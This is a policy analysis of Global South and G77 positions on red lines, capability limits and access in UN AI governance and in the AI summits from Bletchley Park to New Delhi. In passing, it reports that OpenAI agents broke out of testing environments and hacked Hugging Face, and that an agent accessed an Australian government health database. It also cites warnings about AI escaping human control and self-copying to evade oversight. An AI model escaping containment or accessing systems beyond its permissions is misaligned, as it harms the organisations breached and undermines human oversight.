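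China's role makes the statements even harder to interpret. Because China joins in them, they have to suit a country that builds frontier models and is a target of export controls. The warning about technology flows would suit Beijing, but it would also suit Cuba, which has been under American sanctions for decades, and any poor country that wants cheaper chips. The text doesn't show which of these interests led to the warning, or why the statements don't mention bans. China may have preferred to leave bans out, or nobody may have raised the subject.

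### From the Geneva speeches to the summary

UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities at the Geneva Dialogue, alongside safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD. A transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* shows that he applied the term to human rights. He said that AI must never strip people of dignity or entrench discrimination, and that a human must make every high-stakes decision in justice, healthcare and policing. These are broad limits on how AI is used. His red lines included none of the capability limits on the Global Call's list.

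Guterres dealt with frontier systems under safety, where he asked for common baselines and shared methods to evaluate and verify risks. The proposed child safety pledge also came under safety, although its rule that no company should allow its AI to generate sexual images of children closely resembles a red line. He also called for a ban on "killer robots", while acknowledging that the Dialogue covered only civilian AI.

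Delegations from 163 countries took part, with over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Afterwards the co-chairs identified four areas of emerging convergence, which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In brief, they are:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
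- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, so investment, cooperation and access to technology are essential.
- Everyone must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

None of the four contains a red line or any other prohibition. The table compares them with what the G77 and Guterres had asked for.

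| Subject | G77, April to July 2026 | Guterres in Geneva | The four convergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | Main demand | A priority | Yes |
| Global Fund for AI | Asked for discussion of it in April | Promised recommendations | Investment in general, no fund |
| Technology transfer | Yes | Not mentioned | Access to relevant technologies |
| Environmental impact | Asked for in April and May | A priority | Not mentioned |
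| Common baselines for frontier systems | Not mentioned | A priority | Not mentioned |
| Red lines | Not mentioned | A priority | Not mentioned |
| Protection of children | Not mentioned | Proposed a pledge | Yes |

The Group of 77 considerably influenced the subject matter. Two of the four convergences are mainly about development, and the remark that access alone is not enough closely matches the group's speech. The group had less success with specifics. Technology transfer became "access to relevant technologies", and the Global Fund and policy space do not appear.

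The G77 did not ask for red lines, but that alone does not explain why they dropped out. The group twice asked for attention to the environment, and Guterres made it a priority, yet it did not become a convergence. The protection of children did, although the group's statements never mentioned it. The G77's support was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, and a subject probably had to be one on which few governments disagreed. The convergences are also the judgement of two ambassadors, so they are a poor guide to what anyone opposed. Red lines did have supporters in Geneva that week. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes a stakeholder meeting where participants pressed governments to agree on some.

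The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will provide a better test. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a G77 member, and South Korea as its co-chairs. If a state proposes red lines as a priority area in the co-chairs' consultations, the G77 will have to accept the proposal, resist it or admit that its members are divided.

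### The Global Fund for AI

By 2025, the group's demand for finance centred on a Global Fund for AI, which a UN advisory body had recommended. In the Global Digital Compact, states asked the Secretary-General for ways to pay for capacity-building. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* limits that request to "voluntary financing options", so no country would have to contribute to the fund.

Guterres's report on those options sorted countries into five tiers, from those where AI was nascent to those that develop it. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, a fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a set of countries from the lowest tier to the second within two to four years, and help some others reach the third. Governments and philanthropies would supply the core money. The aim was for every country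 to have a national strategy and a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. A ceiling on frontier AI would hardly affect such a programme, so the group's most concrete request for money does not conflict with capability limits.

By February 2026 the target was $3 billion. Guterres told the New Delhi summit that this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the UN's published text of the speech. In Geneva, he said private investors had put nearly half a trillion dollars into AI infrastructure in the previous year, and the target is about 0.6% of that. Shared equally among the G77's 130 or so members, it would come to roughly $23 million each.

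Even that money was not yet available, because the fund had not been set up. In April the G77 pointed out that the fund was missing from the Dialogue's draft programme. In July the South Centre still called it "proposed", and Guterres said he would "shortly" send the General Assembly his recommendations for it. There is no public sign that any government or company has paid into such a fund since.

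## Why limits on frontier AI were seen as protecting the leaders

The G77 made many requests in its statements and almost no accusations, but individual governments were blunter. In September 2026 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned the UN Security Council that an AI safety agenda could become a strategy for shutting other countries out of the technology. His warning was a version of the lock-in argument, which holds that limits on frontier AI would make the current leaders' advantage permanent.

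The argument has a precedent in development economics. In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the South Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang argued that rich countries industrialised using tariffs and subsidies, then pressed poorer countries to do without them. A minister who accepts this account has reason to be wary when the countries with the best AI, or their companies, propose limits on how capable anyone's AI may become.

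### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the lock-in argument has five premises:

1. The leaders already hold the capabilities that a ceiling would deny to others.
2. The leaders write the thresholds.
3. Compliance and verification cost latecomers more, relative to their means.
4. Controls on chips and open-weight models cut off the cheapest route to AI.
5. Attention to catastrophe displaces harms that people in developing countries already suffer.

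If all five are true, a limit that its sponsors present as protection for everybody would mainly protect the leaders. But someone who opposes a ban on open-weight models can rely on the fourth alone, and the fifth could be true even of a limit that treated every country alike.

Dar said existing divides would get worse if a few set the pace of the frontier while restrictions held others back, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). The Council had heard a similar concern a year earlier, when Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told it that progress in AI was too concentrated (UN News, 2025).

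*UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) argues that standards reflect the assumptions of whoever drafts them, and that everyone else pays to adapt. Early advantages then compound, so the standard that prevails may simply be the one that arrived first. Schoemaker leads work on digital technology at a UN University research centre.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who took their first degrees in India, opposed export controls, licences for powerful models and bans on open-weight releases, which they grouped as nonproliferation. They argued that such policies would concentrate the market and leave society dependent on a few systems that could all fail in the same way.

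In 2023, an open letter asked for a pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist born in Ethiopia, and three co-authors responded with an early and well-known statement on present harms. They wrote that the letter's signatories had worried about imagined future risks and overlooked exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power.

These scholars built their careers in Britain or the United States, and none of them represents a government. Their work makes the lock-in argument more credible, but it is weak evidence that ministers in Nigeria or Bangladesh believe it.

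### What governments said in September 2026

Governments spoke about AI that month in the General Debate, where each UN member gives a speech, and in a Security Council session on 23 September. France convened the session, which was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Council's debate on AI a year earlier had been broader. Speakers at that debate called AI a "double-edged sword" that could speed development or, as a weapon, threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

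In 2026 the UN Security Council heard from executives of three leading AI companies. Speakers warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, asked for a licensing system for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). This would be a capability limit, since developers would need permission to build or release certain systems.

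Pakistan went furthest towards accepting a limit. According to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026), Dar welcomed the recognition that no company or country could manage the risks alone, and that competition was driving a race nobody could win safely. Dar also said that humans must stay in control of limiting the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, which is closer to a capability limit than anything in the G77's statements. But Dar insisted that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Dar said decisions about risks that everybody would bear could not be left to "a handful of companies or capitals", and wanted to move them to UN forums open to all states, though Pakistan had also joined a new AI cooperation organisation led by China.

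Pakistan had taken a similar position for at least a year. In the Council's 2025 debate, Defence Minister Khawaja Asif opposed "technological monopoly" and said that states should prohibit applications without meaningful human control, the Associated Press of Pakistan reported. In November 2026, its envoy asked the Council for guardrails against an AI arms race and for strict human control of nuclear decisions, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a better-funded rival next door, so its interest in military restraint is unusually strong for a developing country.

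Nigeria rejected a risk-first approach to AI in its address to the General Assembly on 24 September, which Vice President Kashim Shettima read on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. Its best-known line is "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Shettima went on to compare AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). He said that much of the anxiety about AI reflected distrust between people, and then described Nigeria's investments in broadband, research and start-ups.

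The two paragraphs on AI in Nigeria's speech contain no complaint about thresholds, chips or exclusion. Nigeria objected that fear is a poor guide to a technology with many good uses, a view someone could hold even if every country had equal access to AI. Elsewhere in the speech, Nigeria objected to unequal power and demanded at least two permanent African seats on the Security Council, but it did not connect this to AI. Kashifu Inuwa, the head of Nigeria's IT agency, came closer to the fairness complaint that week by asking for an inclusive approach that would not deepen existing inequalities (Ajasa, 2026, *UNGA 81*).

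Argentina also rejected early regulation, but for free-market reasons. President Javier Milei said that government control of AI innovation would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised no regulation in advance, limited liability for companies operating with AI agents, and tax incentives, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Neither more votes for developing countries nor a Global Fund for AI would answer this objection.

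Barbados, South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo asked to help write the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that AI needed rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said that Africa must have a stake in the rules on developing and deploying AI. In the Council, DR Congo's foreign minister objected to receiving norms made elsewhere and said that technological change should not reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades, according to Dunya News.

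South Africa and DR Congo also linked AI to their minerals, which in DR Congo's case include cobalt. The AI industry needs materials these countries mine, which gives their request some bargaining power. Barbados has nothing comparable to withhold, and argued only that the rules for a technology affecting every state should be open to all of them.

India and Bangladesh fit none of the three positions well. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access so that the digital divide would not become an AI divide. They probably differ because India has companies that could build large models and would be hurt by a rule against it, while Bangladesh mostly needs to get AI from others.

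| Country | Speaker | Main point on AI | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Dar, foreign minister | Takes calls to slow the frontier seriously, if slowing does not hold others back | Conditional support |
| Nigeria | Shettima, vice president | Fear should not decide the future of a useful technology | Rejects a risk-first approach |
| Argentina | Milei, president | No regulation in advance | Rejects it on free-market grounds |
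| Barbados | Mottley, prime minister | Every state should have the chance to shape the rules | Seat at the table |
| South Africa | Lamola, foreign minister | Africa needs a stake in the rules | Seat at the table |
| DR Congo | Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister; Suminwa, prime minister | Norms need developing countries' participation; support for a capacity-building fund | Seat at the table, and access |
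| India | Jaishankar, external affairs minister | Each nation may develop its own models | Freedom to build |
| Bangladesh | Rahman, prime minister | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Access |

Of these eight governments, only Pakistan is on record as saying that limits on frontier AI could protect the leaders. Jahangir and Hendrix quote just a sentence or two from most speeches, so some of the others may have made the point in passing. Even so, not every demand for fairness should be read as opposition to limits. Mottley and Lamola assumed there should be rules, so including their countries in the drafting would meet the objection they raised, although they might have had other objections once they saw the text.

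India's position is harder to reconcile with a capability limit, since a right to develop one's own models is in tension with a ceiling on what those models may do. India did not reject common rules altogether. Sibi George, a senior official in its foreign ministry, had told the Council a year earlier that Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted governance and standards that "address risks, and build trust" (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*). A government can support common standards and still refuse to let others decide how large a model it may train.

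### Which ceilings would bind the leaders first

Whether a ceiling would deny others what the leaders already have depends on how high it is and whether existing systems are exempt. Suppose the leaders' best system scores 100 on a capability scale, a latecomer's scores 60, and both improve by 10 points a year. Without a ceiling, the gap stays at 40 points. With a ceiling of 110 that applies to everyone, the leaders stop after one year and the latecomer catches up after five.

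If the ceiling is set at 80 and the leaders can keep the system they have, the latecomer stops at 80 and stays 20 points behind permanently. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is the standard example of this design, because it let five states keep weapons that it denied to others. A ceiling can therefore lock in the leaders' advantage, but only if it is below their current level and exempts them. Even then, the latecomer in this example ends up closer to the leaders than it would have been without a ceiling. It is worse off only if it would otherwise have caught up.

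The capability limits on the Global Call's list, by contrast, would apply to everyone, and only companies at the frontier are close to breaking them. According to the Center on International Cooperation, agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A rule requiring developers to contain their agents would have constrained OpenAI long before it affected a start-up in Lagos or Karachi.

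A ceiling on capability would stop the leaders from moving further ahead, but they would keep their customers, data centres and engineers. A developing country could accept that the ceiling was even-handed and still think it did nothing about the inequality that concerned it.

Licensing is more open to Dar's objection, because it lets companies that qualify carry on and makes the rest stop. If only companies with large safety departments could meet the conditions, the leaders would keep advancing while everyone else stayed where they were. Bengio asked for licences, and Xinhua reported that he also named the concentration of power as one of three major threats from AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Those two positions are compatible only if the licensing authority avoids increasing the concentration.

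A company or country that slows its AI development will want some assurance that nobody will overtake it, and the easiest way to get one is to restrict everyone else's chips and models. Dar's objection makes most sense as a response to such restrictions, since latecomers like Pakistan would gain if the leaders simply slowed down.

Most limits on how AI is used avoid the problem. A clinic, a bank or a farmers' advice service would lose nothing from a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which was Dario Amodei's example for the Council, or from a ban on social scoring.

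Limits can have small drawbacks, depending on how they are drafted. A model that refuses all dangerous questions about viruses may also refuse legitimate ones from a vaccine laboratory in Dakar, and the developer would have to decide which laboratories to trust. A loosely worded ban on social scoring could also cover the household poverty scores that many developing countries use to decide who receives cash benefits. Officials who run such programmes would spot this second problem immediately, which is a practical reason to include them in the drafting.

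### Who writes the thresholds and who pays to comply

The Council session gave some support to the suspicion that the leaders would write the rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Amodei asked for global standards for testing models. Their companies know more about testing frontier models than almost any government, so their methods would probably become the starting point for such standards, whatever their motives.

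Few developing countries could challenge limits on frontier AI on technical grounds. Schoemaker describes delegations without the expertise to follow a technical process, ministries that cannot form a position, and governments with no budget to send anyone to the talks. An open invitation to negotiate does little for a country in that situation. Schoemaker also notes that most existing groups on technology governance choose their own members. A state with nothing to trade has to wait, and may eventually get computing power only on terms it cannot influence, which Schoemaker calls "dependency with better access".

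The suspicion that limits protect the leaders fits less well with how governments behaved. If limits mainly did that, the governments of the leading countries should want them most, yet the United States opposed global governance of AI in the Council. The month's main appeal for control of frontier models came from Finland and Norway, neither of which has a frontier developer, and Kenya and South Africa signed it. The appeal asked for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards. A believer in the lock-in argument could reply that a leading country does not need a treaty when it can restrict chips by itself. That may well be right, but the danger then comes from controls that leading countries impose alone, which a treaty might also restrain.

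The argument about costs is sound but limited. Some compliance costs are roughly the same whatever the size of the developer. If a full safety evaluation cost $5 million, it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 25% to the cost of a $20 million one. These figures are invented, but any fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller budget.

A high threshold solves most of the problem because it exempts smaller developers entirely, but a threshold that is high when states adopt it may be low ten years later. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation. A threshold defined this way will at first cover only a few companies, but as computing gets cheaper, developers in India or Brazil will reach it with ordinary budgets. They will then have to build from scratch the compliance staff and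 procedures that the leaders already have. A treaty could deal with this by requiring the parties to revise the threshold regularly, and developing countries would then care a great deal about who votes on the revisions.

Verification might save poor states money. Amodei proposed systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and check whether others are keeping their commitments. A country with no AI institute of its own can do neither today. Bangladesh would have the same information as Britain if an international body ran the tests and published the results, but would have to rely on the companies' own account if they ran the tests themselves.

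### Controls on chips and open-weight models

The fourth premise is the strongest. Latecomers with little money depend on rented computing power and open-weight models. Chip controls make computing power scarcer and more expensive, and a ban on releasing capable open models would end the supply of new ones. The leaders depend on neither. They already have chips, and the ban would remove some of the cheapest competition for those that sell access to closed models.

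Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made a similar case to the Council. Xinhua reported that Delangue called the unequal distribution of powerful AI a bigger danger than its power alone. Attackers might have it when defenders did not, or only a handful of companies or countries might have it. Delangue proposed greater use of open-source tools. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue had a commercial reason to say this, but the company still wanted more openness after a serious attack by AI agents two months earlier.

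The effect of a release ban would grow over time. A health ministry that had already adapted an open model could keep using it, so the ban would make little difference in its first year. After several years, though, open models would have fallen behind closed ones, which would have kept improving. This lock-in would result from limiting the release of models without limiting their development. If the same ceiling applied to closed models, open ones would not fall as far behind.

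However, the chip controls that developing countries complain about already exist, and no red line produced them. Blocking a treaty would leave the controls in place, while negotiating one would at least give these countries a chance to ask for their removal. There is also a real security case for controlling some model releases. A threshold that covered only models able to give serious help with a biological weapon would leave most open models available. Governments would then dispute where to put the threshold, and those that rely on open models would want it higher than those that do not.

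### Catastrophic risk and harms already felt

Gebru and her co-authors were mainly criticising a debate among American technologists, but developing countries have their own version of the complaint. People there label data for low wages, receive scams that safety teams abroad have not thought of, and live under police forces that buy surveillance tools from foreign suppliers. When they hear that the main danger is a future system beyond human control, they may reasonably ask why present dangers are not urgent enough. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the General Debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm, all of which are questions about systems already in use.

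Others thought that talk of catastrophe was doing damage. Nigeria called it paranoia. Delangue told the Council that science-fiction imagery and descriptions of AI as if it were human were raising public fear and should not drive decisions.

There is little evidence that concern about catastrophe displaced other priorities at the UN. It dominated one Council session but hardly appeared in the G77's statements or the Geneva convergences. The premise is more convincing for a small foreign ministry. If one official covers AI, cybercrime and telecommunications, a long negotiation over self-replicating systems takes time from that official's other work.

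The two sets of concerns also overlap a good deal. Dar's list of dangers included misinformation and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which happen now and would get worse with more capable systems. The loss of one hospital's records to an attack is an ordinary harm that would become a catastrophe if several hundred hospitals lost theirs in the same week. Gebru's worry about concentrated power, Dar's about monopoly and Bengio's third threat are nearly the same. The three would probably disagree about licences as a remedy.

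Several of the limits on use that the Global Call lists also concern present harms, so a government that thought catastrophic risk was a distraction could support those limits without supporting the rest.

### Which countries have the least protection

The main reply to the lock-in argument is that poorer states would suffer most if frontier AI went wrong. France argued in the Council that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Bengio said that no country could contain the risks alone. If that is true, lacking an AI industry does not make a country safer, and it has fewer resources to cope with any harm than countries that have one.

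Earlier disasters support this. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after ransomware attacks on its ministries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply, and many poor countries waited months for their first large deliveries. AI caused none of these events, but they indicate that poorer countries would wait longest for help after an attack or outbreak that AI had made easier. Nigeria acknowledged part of the problem in its speech, warning that cyberattacks exploit the gaps between countries' separate responses. On the day of the Council session, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia is rich and has a national cyber security agency, and many other governments would find such a breach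 much harder to detect or repair.

On this view, the inequality behind the lock-in argument is also a reason for limits. Frontier companies collect most of the profit while people everywhere share the danger, so the companies will take more risk than the rest of the world would choose. Countries with no share in the profit have the most to gain from limits on those companies. Dar's remark that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI supports this conclusion as much as it supports a warning about gatekeeping.

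The reply depends on how likely a government thinks such disasters are. Nigeria's leaders evidently thought the fear was exaggerated, and for them a small chance of a large loss may matter less than hospitals and schools that need money now. The reply also holds only if limits would work. A criminal group will ignore a ban on AI-enabled attacks, so a ban protects Costa Rica only if it makes developers withhold the dangerous capability or makes governments pursue the attackers.

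Poor countries' need for protection from AI-enabled attacks does not justify every limit, because they also need AI to defend themselves. Bank security teams increasingly use the same kind of model as the attackers. A rule that kept such models from Bangladesh's central bank while criminals used stolen or illegal copies would leave the bank worse off. A government with this worry could fully support a ban on designing biological weapons but still reject a limit on releasing cyber-capable models unless its own defenders were guaranteed access to them.

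## How the AI summits moved from catastrophic risk to access

In November 2023, 28 countries at the first AI summit warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. These warnings disappeared at the Paris summit in 2025. In February 2026, governments at the fourth summit, in New Delhi, endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk". India, the host, wanted to talk about access and development, but the earlier change in Paris suggests that developing countries' priorities were not the only reason concern about frontier AI faded.

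The counts of developing countries below include China and Mexico, and leave out Türkiye and the former Soviet republics.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain convened the Bletchley Park summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twelve of the 28 countries represented were developing countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria. All 28 agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). In it they acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, intentional or not, and expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study the risks together and to write their own policies, which could differ, but they set no limits on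 frontier AI.

The same governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, but they gave the subject one sentence in a text mostly about risk.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. President Yoon Suk-yeol proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as values for AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). Safety therefore stopped being the only theme while two rich countries were hosting. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), and Singapore was the only developing country among them.

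Ministers from a larger group of 27 countries, 11 of them developing, agreed to a second text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They were much more specific about danger than the governments at Bletchley Park had been. They wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it gave real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. These descriptions closely match two of the capability limits on the Global Call's list. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

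In Seoul, sixteen AI companies voluntarily committed to set their own thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No other promise in the summit series has come as close to a capability limit.

Ten developing countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, signed both the Bletchley and the Seoul ministerial texts. This is good evidence that their governments could accept strong language about catastrophic risk alongside promises of capacity-building. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the Global South, because the hosts chose whom to invite, and China and Brazil are missing from the Seoul ministers' list. Governments can also agree to look for a threshold much more easily than they can agree to obey one.

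### Paris

France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-host. Its stated aims were to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides. Fifty-eight states, 18 of them developing countries, signed the final statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission.

The signatories put "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" first among the statement's six priorities (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They did not mention catastrophic harm, severe risks or the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. They praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they undertook to address was the one AI poses to "information integrity", which mainly means false or misleading content.

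The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. According to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Britain thought it was unclear on global governance and did too little about national security. The United States thought the whole discussion had been too cautious. Its vice president, J. D. Vance, wanted the summits to discuss opportunities and complained of excessive European regulation.

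### New Delhi

India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series on its own. The organisers chose "impact" as the theme, under the headings of people, planet and progress. They set up seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, science and sharing AI resources.

S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said at an event two months earlier that the organisers had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" and wanted to concentrate on what AI could do for human development (transcript in CSIS, *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, 2025). Krishnan regarded AI as the one opportunity many developing countries had to leapfrog, and in an earlier speech, quoted by the Atlantic Council, had called it "probably the last opportunity" for them to grow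 rich before they grew old.

Krishnan attributed the positive outlook to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who had repeatedly said that people should not look at AI with fear. That message is closer to Nigeria's objection to "paranoia" than to the lock-in argument. It also carried little political risk in India. In a Pew survey mentioned at the same event, 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans.

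India had commercial aims too. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* reported that India aimed to present itself as the provider of AI services "for the whole world", and that democratising access to computing power, data and algorithms came last on the list of goals. Singh and colleagues report that companies announced more than $200 billion of investment around the summit and that about 600,000 people attended. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

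The declaration reflects India's theme but promises developing countries little. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) recognises the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible to "all countries". It does not use the phrase "developing countries", which appears in both the Bletchley and Paris texts. It also leaves out technology transfer, finance and the UN, three of the G77's main concerns. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the governments mostly just "take note" of initiatives or "recognize" them.

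| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's stated aim | Safe development of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusiveness | Public interest and narrower digital divides | Impact on people, planet and progress |
| Countries in the declaration | 28 | 27 | 58 | 87 in the embassy's list |
| Developing countries among them | 12 (43%) | 11 (41%) | 18 (31%) | 39 (45%) |
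| Wording on catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", with examples and a plan for thresholds | None | None; "potential security aspects" of AI |
| Wording on access | Welcomes help for developing countries' AI capacity | Joint research and training with developing countries | Accessibility is the first priority; help with capacity-building | Affordable access to AI resources for all countries |

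After the summit, the list of signatories grew from 88 countries and organisations on 21 February to 91 by 24 February with the addition of Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). One more had joined by March. China, Russia and all the G7 countries signed. Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, are not on the embassy's list, which includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Fewer than a third of developing countries had signed by late February, so the declaration, unlike a G77 statement, is not a common position of the Global South.

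Some of the summit's other documents cover access in more detail, but fewer governments supported them. Twenty-five countries and organisations endorsed a charter on spreading AI resources more widely. The working group on safety proposed the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests and good practice for countries with few resources. The group's chair, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, said it had not received enough money to develop anything new (Singh and Ravindran 2026, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*).

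Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, signed separate voluntary commitments to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Ravindran said the organisers had kept the commitments "lightweight" and that two unnamed companies had still declined to sign. Better testing in more languages would help with safety, which is weaker in languages with little training data. But neither commitment could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, whereas the Seoul commitments could in principle.

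### Red lines on the sidelines

The organisers of the Global Call had hoped that states would endorse some first red lines in New Delhi, but the declaration does not endorse any. On 18 February the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held a panel at the main venue on enforcing red lines. Participants included government representatives and Anita Gurumurthy, who runs the Indian organisation IT for Change, according to its *Panel Discussion Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines* (2026).

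On the same day, the campaign's supporters held an invitation-only workshop at a hotel in the city. AI Safety Connect (2026), which co-organised the day's programme, listed speakers from the Brazilian and Danish foreign ministries and from Singapore's digital regulator. Their participation is evidence of interest, but speaking at a workshop does not commit an official's government to anything.

Red lines seem to have had little support from the main stage. Guterres asked for guardrails to preserve human agency, oversight and accountability, but did not mention red lines, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). He made red lines a priority only five months later, at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Modi called for responsible governance as well as wider access, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *India AI summit*.

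Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) partly blamed the summit's format. The programme covered virtually every topic in AI, and the organisation found that this made it hard to build a coalition around any one of them. Its staff heard several ideas on the sidelines, including red lines. They noted that a week later the US government cut ties with Anthropic because the company would not remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Both uses are on the Global Call's list of red lines, and in this case only the company's own policy prevented them.

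### Whether the summits abandoned safety

Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four summits' declarations and found 15 at Bletchley Park, 14 in the Seoul leaders' text, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The Paris count overstates how much that declaration discussed safety, because it includes two uses of "safe" in lists of adjectives and one mention of the Bletchley summit's name.

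Ravindran rejected the view that India had sidelined safety, and said more than 60% of the summit's events and discussions were relevant to it. But this figure covered sessions on "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters", so it doesn't measure how much time participants spent on safety, let alone on frontier risks. Many governments in the Global South want AI for basic healthcare and schooling, and Ravindran argued more convincingly that it would be a mistake to open a conversation with them by announcing a "0.0001 percent existential risk".

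That is sensible advice if the risk is one in a million. Many safety researchers think it is at least 1%, which is ten thousand times higher, and a health minister would have good reason to want to hear about a risk that large. People therefore disagree about how to open a summit partly because they disagree about the size of the danger. Some writers object to the emphasis on existential risk however likely it is. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argued before the summit that stories about existential risk often overshadow more immediate problems.

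Other participants also saw more attention to safety in New Delhi than the declaration suggests. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, which covers dangerous-capability thresholds, and several panels dealt with testing. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reported so much talk of global cooperation and shared tools that it "almost seemed like a shift back" to Bletchley Park. Yet Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the summits' titles and feared that it was disappearing from their agendas too, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation, risks*.

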